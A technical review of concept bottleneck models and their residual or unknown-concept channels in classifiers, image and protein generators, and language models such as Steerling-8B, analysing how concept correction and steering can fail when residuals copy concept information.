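The residual changes in proportion to the change in the concept logit, so the exact value that a correction assigns matters more than in an ordinary CBM. Marcou and colleagues use the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, which sets the logit of a concept marked "present" to its 95th percentile. Suppose that percentile is 3, but the model has already given the concept a logit of 4. A person who confirms that the concept is present then *lowers* its logit by 1. With a covariance of 0.6, the residual falls by 0.6, as if the evidence for the concept had become weaker.

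SCBMs have an alternative rule that avoids this. It finds the logits that best fit the corrected values without moving any logit away from the truth or outside the range that is plausible under the predicted distribution. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with three simpler rules and found no overall winner. For their model trained on corrections, the percentile rule reduced the area under the curve from 0.971 to 0.904, a bigger change than the links had made. But the percentile rule did as well as entering probabilities near 0 and 1 for an SCBM with a separate covariance for each image and corrections in random order. That set-up is the closest to the one Marcou and colleagues used.

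### How the model learns its links

The training objective is the equally weighted sum of four terms: a concept loss, a task loss, a penalty that discourages unnecessary links, and the corrected-concept loss. The two kinds of link are trained very differently.

The concept loss rewards draws in which all the concepts are right at once, so the model learns from the data which concept errors occur together and encodes those links in Σ_cc. The residual has no true values, so no similar loss trains Σ_rc. The ordinary task loss can change Σ_rc, but it uses draws made without corrections, so it doesn't test whether a correction moves the residual in a useful direction. Only the corrected-concept loss tests this, because Marcou and colleagues compute it after the residual has moved.

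### Accuracy and correction curves

The table gives percent accuracy before any correction, using 20 residual dimensions.

| Model | Birds, complete | Birds, incomplete | Animals, complete | Animals, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| SCBM, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
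| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM without corrected-concept loss | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With incomplete concepts, the Res-SCBM is 19 points more accurate than the SCBM on the birds and 23 points more accurate on the animals. With complete concepts, the residual makes little difference.

On the bird dataset with incomplete concepts, the Res-SCBM also does better than the CEM and the ordinary network. That lead depends on the corrected-concept loss. Without it, the Res-SCBM's accuracy is 64.4%, about the same as that of the other two models. The training set has only about 24 photographs per species, and the true concepts probably give the label predictor cleaner information about each species than the photographs do.

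Marcou and colleagues then corrected concepts in random order. On the bird dataset with an incomplete concept set, the Res-SCBM's accuracy rose above 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. A linear classifier gets 84.9% from those concepts alone, so the residual was still contributing information. The CEM was about as accurate at that point, but the Res-SCBM was ahead after the first few corrections, possibly because it links the named concepts to one another and the CEM does not.

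The animal results are less favourable. The first few corrections slightly lowered the concepts' average AUC, which recovered as corrections continued. The SCBM showed a similar dip on the complete animal dataset, so the residual is not the only possible cause. On that dataset, the Res-SCBM also stayed below 100% accuracy when all 85 concepts were correct, even though a linear classifier can identify the species perfectly from them. The label predictor must have given the residual some unnecessary weight.

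### Twenty dimensions and five hundred

Marcou and colleagues stress-tested the model by training it on the incomplete bird dataset with 20 and with 500 residual dimensions, each with and without the corrected-concept loss.

Without the loss, correcting concepts made the model with 20 dimensions more accurate but hardly changed the model with 500, even when all 22 concepts were correct. With the loss, both models responded strongly to corrections, and their curves were similar.

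The concepts' AUC rose by similar amounts in all these models, so the corrections improved the concepts, including those linked to the corrected ones. In the large model without the loss, however, this improvement had little effect on the decision.

That model also had a Gaussian link between its concepts and residual, so the link alone is not enough to keep corrections useful. Either the link was too weak to move the residual much, or the residual moved in ways that did not help the label predictor. Marcou and colleagues do not report how far the residual moved, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

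### The link or the loss

The experiments compare models with and without the loss, but not with and without the link between concepts and residual. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBMs offer a partial comparison because they lack this link and use the same incomplete set of bird concepts. The table shows how corrections affected accuracy in each case.

| Model | Residual | Without corrected-concept loss | With it |
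|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM, no link | Small | Improved | Not reported |
| Hybrid CBM, no link | 500 dimensions | No improvement | Large improvement |
| Res-SCBM | 20 dimensions | Improved | Larger improvement |
| Res-SCBM | 500 dimensions | Almost no change | Large improvement |

In both designs, corrections remain useful with a small residual, lose most of their effect with a large one, and regain it with the loss. This suggests that the loss accounts for most of the benefit in the stress test, and that the link may add little.

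The accuracies themselves are not comparable because the training set-ups differed. Espinosa Zarlenga also corrected related attributes together, which leaves fewer errors that could be corrected through links among concepts.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against the link. The corrected-concept loss trains the link to move the residual usefully, so without that loss the link gets little relevant training. A better experiment would keep the loss and the links among concepts but fix Σ_rc at zero. An experiment that takes less compute would leave the trained Res-SCBM's residual unchanged during corrections. If the curves stayed the same, the update would be unnecessary.

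The link might matter most when people correct only some of the concepts, because the Gaussian formula works for any subset. Verghese and colleagues had found that partial corrections can do harm, but Marcou and colleagues did not measure that harm, so it is unknown whether their update reduces it.

### Dependence that a correction doesn't use

A concept and a residual can be closely related without the residual moving after a correction. Over a whole dataset, the covariance between a concept logit z_c and a residual logit z_r is

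Cov(z_c, z_r) = average of Σ_cr(x) + Cov(μ_c(x), μ_r(x)).

A correction uses only Σ_cr(x), which describes how the concepts and the residual vary together for a single image x. It does not use the covariance of the means, which describes how the predictions vary together across images.

If the residual's mean equals the concept's mean on every image but Σ_cr(x) is always zero, the residual is a copy of the concept, and the two are highly correlated across the dataset. Yet correcting the concept leaves the residual unchanged, as in an ordinary hybrid. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later work encourage stronger covariance within each image. This limit could also explain the flat curve at 500 dimensions, though they did not test that.

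Another limit is the size of the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts, the model needs 903 separate variances and covariances per image if the residual has 20 dimensions, and 136,503 if it has 500. A linear layer that computes the larger set from the 512 features of a ResNet-18 backbone has about 70 million weights, roughly six times as many as the backbone. An SCBM can instead learn one covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which requires far fewer parameters but cannot adapt to each image.

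The residual dimensions also remain unnamed, so when a person corrects "black wings", part of the change in the decision may now come through dimensions whose meaning nobody knows. The covariances offer some clues, since a dimension that varies with "flippers" and "hairless" may relate to sea mammals. Marcou and colleagues plotted the covariances for two animal images and found that the patterns differed across dimensions and images, but they left the interpretation to future work.

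### The conflict with independence penalties

Penalties on shared information push the residual towards independence from the concepts. A Res-SCBM needs the two to depend on each other, because the residual cannot respond to a correction when Σ_rc is zero. Marcou and colleagues want a residual that supplies missing information but is related closely enough to the concepts to change with them. Zabounidis and colleagues, however, found that reducing the overlap between residual and concepts made corrections more robust. Marcou and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained under a penalty on shared information.

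The two aims can be compatible in principle, because the penalties apply to dependence across the dataset, while a correction uses dependence within one image. In the earlier tumour example, an independence penalty would allow the residual that recorded whether a tumour was unusual for its grade.

Suppose that an image clearly shows that the cancer has spread but leaves the grade uncertain. The tumour is then either low-grade and unusual or high-grade and not unusual, so the logits for "high-grade" and "unusual" have a negative covariance, say −0.8, with variances of 1. The model predicts −2 for "high-grade" and 2 for "unusual". When a doctor corrects the grade and its logit rises to 3, the logit for "unusual" falls by 4, to −2. A label predictor that can compute XOR still concludes, correctly, that the cancer has spread, whereas the same correction with a fixed residual produced the wrong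 answer.

The covariance would have to be positive for an image that clearly shows no spread, so one covariance matrix for the whole dataset could not handle both cases. A Res-SCBM computes a separate matrix for each image, but its label predictor is linear, so it could not apply the XOR rule that this residual requires.

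## Unknown-concept channels in image generators, protein models and text models

A good set of concepts can contain everything a classifier needs to choose a label, but no list of concepts fully specifies the whole image or text that a generator has to produce. Each face in CelebA, for example, comes with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which hold at most 40 bits of information, while an uncompressed colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits. Much of that is redundant, but two people with the same 40 attributes still look different. Designers of generative concept models therefore include a residual channel from the start, usually called unknown concepts or an unsupervised layer.

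A generated face has no true hair colour, so instead of correcting that concept, a person sets it to whatever value they want, which is called steering. Like correction in a classifier, steering may fail if the residual channel carries its own version of the concept.

### Concept layers in image generators

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to three kinds of image generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and rebuild images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps.

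The layer works like a concept embedding model (CEM), which mixes two vectors for each concept, but it also computes one extra vector, the unknown embedding, which has no label. The rest of the generator receives all these vectors side by side. To steer the image, a person replaces a concept's predicted probability with 1 or 0. Training minimises

task loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss.

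The orthogonality loss for one image is the average of

|cos(wᵢ, w_u)|

over all the concepts, where wᵢ is the vector for concept i and w_u is the unknown embedding. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ismail and colleagues wanted to stop the unknown embedding from being a transformed copy of the known concepts.

The orthogonality loss does not block two other routes for extra information. The concept vectors themselves can leak it, as in any CEM. In the diffusion model, the concept layer follows the middle block of a U-Net, and the network's skip connections carry detail around both.

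To measure control, Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each attribute in real images with at least 98% accuracy. For each attribute, they collected 1,000 generated images in which the classifier did not detect it, switched the concept on, regenerated the images and counted how many now had the attribute. The table shows the average success rate in percent. The comparison models either receive the desired attributes as an input or use them to guide generation.

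| Model | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Best rival GAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Best rival diffusion model | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Rival VAE | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Models with a concept layer do better in every comparison, but even the best one fails to add the attribute about three-quarters of the time. Success varies widely between attributes. The GAN with a concept layer succeeded 53.7% of the time for "male" but 8.2% of the time for "mouth open", compared with 13.5% for a rival GAN on "mouth open".

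Adding the concept layer hardly changed image quality. On the faces, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure, was 9.1 for a GAN with the layer and 9.0 for one without it. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

Ismail and colleagues then removed one part of the GAN at a time:

| Version | Steering success (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 25.6 |
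| No orthogonality loss | 19.9 |
| No unknown embedding | 16.5 |
| No concept loss | 11.0 |

Removing the unknown embedding raised the FID to 44.1, which confirms that the generator needs a residual. Steering also got worse, which is more surprising because the concepts no longer competed with the unknown embedding. The concept vectors probably had to encode the rest of the face as well, so switching one changed more than its attribute. The classifiers were trained on real photographs, so they may also have misclassified the poor images.

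The orthogonality loss raised the success rate by 5.7 points, far more than the 0.5-point variation the paper reports for the complete model. But Ismail and colleagues did not check whether the unknown embedding still contained the concepts.

### A perpendicular copy

The loss can be zero even when the unknown embedding contains a perfect copy of a concept. Let c be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let u be a variable independent of c that is also either 1 or −1. The table shows three possible models with two-dimensional vectors.

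| Concept vector | Unknown embedding | Size of the cosine | What the unknown embedding reveals about c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c, 0) | (c, 0) | 1 | Everything |
| (c, 0) | (0, c) | 0 | Everything |
| (c, 0) | (u, 0) | 1 | Nothing |

In the second row, the product of the two vectors is c × 0 + 0 × c = 0 for every image, so the loss is at its minimum. But the rest of the generator can still recover the concept from either vector, and steering changes only one of them. In the third row, the loss is at its maximum, although the two vectors share no information.

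The cosine is a poor guide because it compares the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, but the next layer has separate weights for each vector, so matching coordinates need not mean the same thing. Rotating the unknown embedding and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights would leave every generated image the same, but could change the loss from 1 to 0. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves a related result, that the values along two directions in a feature space can be dependent or independent whether or not the directions are perpendicular.

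The loss does prevent the copy in the first row, where the unknown embedding points in the same direction as the concept vector or in exactly the opposite direction. Gradient descent may weaken the copy instead of rotating it, which could explain why the loss helped the GAN, but this isn't guaranteed. Because the cosine doesn't depend on vector length, the loss also doesn't limit how strongly the unknown embedding affects the image.

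### A protein model with 718 concepts

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used the same loss on a larger scale in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model typically learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the visible ones. Their model, CB-pLM, comes in sizes from 24 million to 3 billion parameters and has 718 concepts. Most concepts describe things like a protein's species or function. Fourteen are properties a program can compute from the chain, such as its electric charge or its GRAVY index, which measures how strongly it repels water.

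CB-pLM predicts the concepts once for the whole protein and multiplies each value by a learned vector. It also computes an unknown embedding for each position in the chain. The orthogonality loss compares that embedding with all the concept vectors joined together. A single linear layer scores the possible amino acids, so, as in PCBM-h, raising a concept adds a fixed amount to each score, whatever the unknown embedding contains.

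The linear layer learns from true concepts instead of predicted ones. Apart from any effect of the orthogonality loss, this encourages the layer to use the concepts, because the computed properties describe the whole protein, including the quarter of it that training hides. For example, if a chain of 100 amino acids has 12 aromatic ones (those with a ring of atoms) and six of them are among the 75 visible amino acids, the other six must be among the 25 hidden ones. The unknown embedding can represent the number of visible aromatic amino acids, but only the concept supplies the total. Havasi and colleagues' hospital data had a similar advantage.

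In this example, some overlap even helps. The model needs the difference between the total and the visible number, so its unknown embedding should contain the visible number. If a person raises the value of the aromaticity concept, the difference grows and the model fills the gaps with more aromatic amino acids.

To test steering, Ismail and colleagues hid 5% of each protein, set one of the 14 computed properties to its highest or lowest value, and had the model fill in the hidden parts. They could then calculate the property exactly, without a classifier. The property moved in the right direction almost every time, over 15 percentage points more often than in the rival models, and the average change was three times as large. When they steered GRAVY and charge together, both moved in the right direction in 94% of cases.

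The set-up makes success easier than it sounds. To raise a property, the experiments started from the 10,000 proteins with the lowest values, and to lower it, from the 10,000 with the highest. Filling gaps in such extreme proteins with typical amino acids tends to move them towards the average even without steering, so chance performance is probably above the 50% that the paper assumes. The experiments also hid the amino acids that did most to push the property the wrong way. In a separate test, steering had twice the effect when these amino acids were hidden as when random ones were. One of the two rival designs had to use random positions, but the other used the same selection method, so the comparison with the second is fairer.

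The concept layer did not consistently reduce quality. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among, so lower is better. On a set of antibodies, CB-pLM with 150 million parameters had a perplexity of 3.20, compared with 2.97 for an ordinary model of the same size. With 24 million parameters, CB-pLM's perplexity was 4.29 and the ordinary model's was 8.20. Larger versions of CB-pLM predicted amino acids better but were no easier to steer.

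The linear layer's weights also show some steering failures in advance. When Ismail and colleagues deliberately scaled the aromaticity labels badly, the weights on that concept came out near zero, and steering it had no effect. However, the weights would not show whether the unknown embedding holds a copy of the concept information, and Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some can remain there. They report no results for a version without the orthogonality loss, so that loss may have contributed little to the good steering results.

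### Training the residual against a classifier

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters. To predict each token (a word or part of a word), their model computes a few concept units alongside an unsupervised layer. A linear layer uses both to score every token in the vocabulary, which makes this a hybrid CBM.

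They found that such a model may rely too much on the unsupervised layer, so they trained that layer against an adversary. The adversary is a linear classifier that learns to predict the concept from the layer's output. Meanwhile, the layer learns to make the classifier's probabilities p₁, p₂, … as equal as possible by minimising

Σ pₖ log pₖ.

This sum is lowest when the classifier gives every concept the same probability. After training, the model no longer needs the classifier.

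The training loss also penalises large weights on the concept units but not on the unsupervised layer. This biases the model towards getting its information from the unsupervised layer, and the adversary partly counteracts that bias.

The concepts came from the labels of four datasets: positive or negative for film reviews and Yelp reviews, four topics for news, and 14 categories, such as "company" or "plant", for encyclopedia entries from DBpedia. Sun and colleagues steered the model by setting one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, and had it write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text matched the concept. The table shows success rates in percent.

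| | Film reviews | Yelp | News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversary | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Without adversary | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Random choice of concept | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |

The adversary made a large difference on every dataset. Without it, steering on news and DBpedia still succeeded two to three times as often as chance, so the concept units had some influence. Sun and colleagues describe the results without the adversary as close to random, but that fits only the film reviews.

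Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the generated text by its perplexity under the original Llama 3 8B. On film reviews, perplexity was 116 with the adversary and 59 without it. On the other datasets, the adversary raised it by at most 7%. The concept model itself scored worse on Yelp than an ordinary fine-tuned model, with a perplexity of 13.0 compared with 6.6. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because the perplexity of non-fluent text can reach about 500.

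### What a linear adversary can miss

Unlike the orthogonality loss, the adversary searches the whole unsupervised layer for the concept. It would detect the perpendicular copy (0, c), because a linear classifier can put its weight on the second coordinate.

A linear classifier can detect only some copies of concept information in the unsupervised units. If all concepts are equally common, the best linear classifier gives them equal probabilities exactly when each unsupervised unit has the same average for every concept. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between the units and the concepts, so even a perfectly trained linear adversary misses the same copies as a covariance penalty.

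For example, suppose that two unsupervised units encode four equally common next words:

| Units | Next word | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | goal | Sports |
| (1, 1) | striker | Sports |
| (0, 1) | shares | Business |
| (1, 0) | merger | Business |

Each unit averages 0.5 for both topics, so the best linear classifier can only give each topic a probability of one half. Yet the final layer can pick the right word every time. If a word has the code v and the units have the values u, the layer can give that word the score

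2(v₁u₁ + v₂u₂) − (v₁ + v₂),

which is linear in u and highest when u = v. The adversary finds no trace of the topic, but the unsupervised layer alone determines whether the next word is about sports or business.

A non-linear classifier trained on the finished layer would detect this code. A new linear classifier could show whether the layer's training had worked only against the original one. Sun and colleagues did not report either test.

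Removing the topic completely would also conflict with writing coherent text. To continue "the striker scored a", the model needs to represent the subject as football, and a single "sports" unit can't distinguish football from tennis. Anything in the unsupervised layer that identifies football also identifies sports, so the adversary works against the ordinary task loss.

### Successful steering with a copy still in place

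Steering can succeed even if the residual contains most of what the model uses. Suppose that a model prefers sports words to business words when the score

s = 0.2n + 0.8r − 5

is positive. Here n is the named "sports" unit and r is a copy in the residual. Both are 10 in a text about sports and 0 in a text about business.

In a business text, the score is −5. Raising n to 10, its normal value for sports, gives −3, so the model is still more likely to produce business words. Raising n to 100 gives 15, and the model switches to sports. This counts as a success in the steering test, although the copy has four fifths of the weight. A test that raised n only to 10 would be closer to a correction in a classifier.

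Steering is also easier in text generation because the model recomputes its residual for every token from the text so far, including the words it has just written. Once steering has produced a few sports words, the residual also begins to indicate sports, which reinforces the change. In a classifier, the residual usually stays fixed after a correction. Sun and colleagues also started without a prompt, so nothing in the residual contradicted the chosen topic at first. Steering the model towards sports halfway through a business article would be a harder test. The image tests were harder in this respect because they began with images that lacked the attribute.

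Steering scores can vary greatly with the test procedure, so they are hard to interpret without knowing it. When Ismail and colleagues inspected 50 steered samples from their VAE themselves, the images matched the chosen values of "male" and "smiling" in 87% of cases. In the test with classifiers, the same kind of model succeeded only 14% of the time for "male" and 19% for "smiling". However, their own inspection used random samples, some of which may already have had the right attributes.

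A more direct test would keep the concepts fixed and swap the residuals of two outputs, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with classifiers. If a smiling face stopped smiling when it was given the residual of a serious face, the residual must have contained information about the smile. None of the three papers reports this test.

### Newer systems and harder tests

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a concept layer to a pretrained image generator instead of training one from scratch. It keeps a 40-dimensional unsupervised embedding, but uses losses that check the effect of interventions during training. These losses are closer to the corrected-concept loss for classifiers than to an orthogonality loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text with Steerling-8B, a language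 model with over 33,000 concepts.

Protein models can also be steered without a trained bottleneck. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) automatically describes every neuron in a protein language model and uses the neurons to steer properties such as molecular weight. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) compares simple steering with a version that uses a generative model to correct the steered internal state. At one moderate strength, simple steering raised GRAVY by 0.08, which was not statistically significant, while the corrected version raised it by 1.58. These methods don't use concept labels during training, but they have no separate residual that a user could test or switch off.

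*Steerable by Design* (2026) tests whether steering of a language model survives prompts written to defeat it. This is much harder than steering without any preceding text, because the context works against the chosen concept. Two ordinary models given steering instructions in the prompt kept only 26% and 19% of their original concept scores, while a model pretrained with steering kept 92% or 88%, depending on the method. The paper separately scores how well the text follows instructions and how fluent it is, so a model can't do well just by repeating words related to the concept.

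Work on single cells tests whether steering leaves everything else unchanged. *scCBGM* (2026) applies concept bottlenecks to measurements of gene activity in individual cells. It examines what a particular cell would have looked like if only one concept had been different. Real data can't show this because nobody can observe the same cell both ways, but a simulator can generate the cell twice with the same random background and a different concept value.

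*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a simulated dataset of 240,000 cells from 150 donors. It changes the concept for a cell's tissue of origin and tests whether the edit suits the individual donor. If a model turned every cell into an average cell of the new tissue, a tissue classifier would label the edited cells correctly, but the model would fail this test because it would lose the donor's own pattern of gene activity, which the residual should preserve. The paper proposes a kernel-based penalty, which can detect non-linear dependence that covariance misses.

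## Steerling-8B, a language model with known, unknown and leftover channels

Steerling-8B is a general-purpose language model with about 8 billion parameters and a concept layer like the one in these generators. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and its developers there, Madsen and colleagues, described its training in a technical report that June. The model has two residual channels instead of one. The first holds "unknown concepts", which the model learned without labels, and the second is a leftover term for whatever the known and unknown concepts don't account for.

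Steerling starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, beginning with the one it predicts with the highest confidence, whereas most language models write strictly from left to right. Its training consists of predicting masked tokens in existing text.

### Three parts that add up to the hidden state

For each token, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h to a linear output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling has a concept module in between, which rewrites the hidden state as

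h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part, k̂, comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts. The leftover is ε = h − k̂ − û.

Substituting this definition into the sum gives h̄ = h, so with all three parts switched on, the output layer receives the same input it would receive without the concept module. If a known concept becomes more active while h stays the same, the leftover changes by the opposite amount, so no score changes. The split affects the output only when something disturbs it, for example when training drops the leftover or a person edits one part and holds the others fixed.

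The model stores the vectors for its more than 100,000 unknown concepts as a product of two smaller matrices, so they all lie in the same 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. This saves a lot of memory. In a small-scale test, storing them this way also lowered the known and unknown concepts' combined share of predictions from about 0.90 to 0.80, and the leftover channel made up the difference.

### Labels and losses

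Guide Labs generated its concept labels automatically. A language model tagged 44 million chunks of text, a clustering step turned the tags into a list of concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion chunks. A chunk is a few sentences long, and its labels don't show which tokens express each concept. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens,

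1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where each k is the concept's activation at one of those tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.64, and a single activation near 1 is enough to satisfy the label.

The labels also mark only concepts that are present. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) explains that a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent". But both this paper and the later one describe an ordinary yes-or-no loss, which treats a missing label as a no. If the code follows the formula, the model learns to suppress concepts that the labelling model overlooked.

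The training objective has three more losses. The language-modelling loss trains the model to predict the masked tokens. The reconstruction loss trains û to match h minus the known part computed from the true labels, which should keep the leftover small. The independence loss, which replaces the orthogonality loss of the earlier generators, penalises covariance between k̂ and û. Like other covariance penalties, it can miss non-linear dependence between the two.

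The reconstruction loss has an odd consequence. If û matched its target perfectly, the leftover would be

ε = k̂(true labels) − k̂(predicted),

which is exactly what is needed to cancel the known concepts' mistakes. A person who then corrected a concept without changing the leftover would in effect apply the correction twice. In practice û can't be perfect, because the hidden state doesn't always reveal the true labels.

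Guide Labs pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 150 billion in a stage called mid-training. Mid-training added a penalty on covariance between the leftover and the known concepts, and raised the dropout rate on the leftover from 0.1 to 0.3. It also limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones. The published pretraining settings include dropout for the leftover and the known concepts but not for the unknown concepts, so training did little to reduce the model's dependence on the unknown concepts.

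### One score taken apart

Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of a known, an unknown and a leftover contribution. In this made-up illustration, the model is answering a patient's message and choosing between two words:

| Contribution | "urgent" | "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Leftover | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total score | 8.0 | 6.0 |

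The known contribution divides further into one term per concept, so a user might see that "emergency medicine" added 0.5 to the score for "urgent". This attribution is exact, so removing that concept while holding everything else fixed lowers the score from 8.0 to 7.5. But removing *all* the known concepts still leaves "urgent" ahead by 7.4 to 5.9, so the model's choice doesn't change.

An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the named concepts matter to the decision, or that a concept's name describes what its vector encodes. The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because the leftover is defined as the difference. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a dominant leftover would make the decomposition exact but uninformative in practice.

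A related objection is that training activations to match labels can produce concepts that people can read but that don't drive the model's decisions. Madsen and colleagues answer that the concepts lie on the path to the output and that the training losses push predictions through them. The identity h̄ = h weakens the claim about the path, since the activations can change without affecting the output. The claim about training is stronger, because dropping the leftover makes the model rely on the known and unknown concepts, though it may rely mostly on the unknown ones.

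### How much each channel carries

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concept module, Madsen and colleagues use

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |leftover|),

where each term is a contribution to the predicted token's score. The table shows this measure after each stage of training. Overlap is the value of the independence loss, for which lower is better. Name match is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a known concept promotes fit its name.

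| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Overlap of known and unknown | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Name match | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The company's figures leave about 11% to 15% for the leftover channel, but they don't separate known from unknown concepts. In the made-up example, the concept contribution for "urgent" is 7.0 / 8.0, or 0.875, almost the same as Steerling's after mid-training, but the known concepts supply only 7.5% of the score for "urgent". Steerling's known concepts may contribute a much larger share, but we can't tell from the published measure.

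Concept contribution also ignores cancellation between channels. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 10 and the leftover adds 2, concept contribution is 0.91, even though the total is 2, the same amount the leftover adds. Overlapping channels could cancel in this way. Overlap and concept contribution both rose during the last third of pretraining and again during instruction tuning, so a higher contribution doesn't necessarily mean that the channels are more cleanly divided.

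Guide Labs counts the unknown concepts as interpretable because people can name them after training. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company examined the tokens each one promotes and found concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors, most unknown concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both groups about equally clear, but it saw the same tokens used to name them. A name based on these tokens describes a concept's effect on the output, which may differ from what activates it.

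The effect of removing the leftover channel depended on when it was removed. In the 2025 design, the module had no leftover. Madsen and colleagues later trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without one, and it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, compared with 36% with the leftover. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They kept the leftover for this reason.

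By contrast, Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that switching off the leftover channel in the finished model only slightly affected several benchmarks. Dropout had prepared that model to work without the channel, and the larger model may also need it less. Neither test removed the unknown concepts, so neither shows how Steerling performs in concept-only mode.

### Benchmarks and the trend with scale

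On seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling averaged 51.6% after mid-training. Six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. According to Madsen and colleagues, those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap widened after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

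These comparisons don't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data and method. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the module on the same data, with the largest using about a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. They conclude that the module lowers performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale.

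The evidence for a *fixed* performance penalty is less clear than the conclusion implies. In the fitted curves, models with the module improved faster as computing power increased. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the long concept list, which takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling. This overhead is unusually large in the smallest models, which makes the trend look better than it is. Steerling's own loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models. Comparing Steerling with a model of the same size without the module would have measured the penalty directly.

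The company's four interpretability measures, which are concept contribution, overlap, name match and the accuracy of concept detection, all improved with scale. Computing power alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among the small models. Steerling scored slightly below the trend on concept contribution (0.876 against a predicted 0.915) and name match (3.77 against 3.87). Because concept contribution includes the unknown concepts, its rise doesn't show that larger models rely more on the named ones.

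### Steering before and after the split

Guide Labs steers Steerling towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. A language model then rates how strongly the generated text expresses the concept and how well it reads, each from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over 72 random concepts.

| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score |
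|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but reduced quality considerably. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers injected them. Mid-training therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond to injected vectors. In a separate comparison, adding these phases raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24.

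*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports another test by the company, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

These tests show that the learned vectors are useful for steering, but they provide little evidence about the known channel. The injection changes the hidden state before the concept module divides it, so the known, unknown and leftover parts can all change. At the last layer, adding a vector to h adds the same vector to h̄, however the module divides h. A correction in a hybrid CBM is harder because the residual stays fixed.

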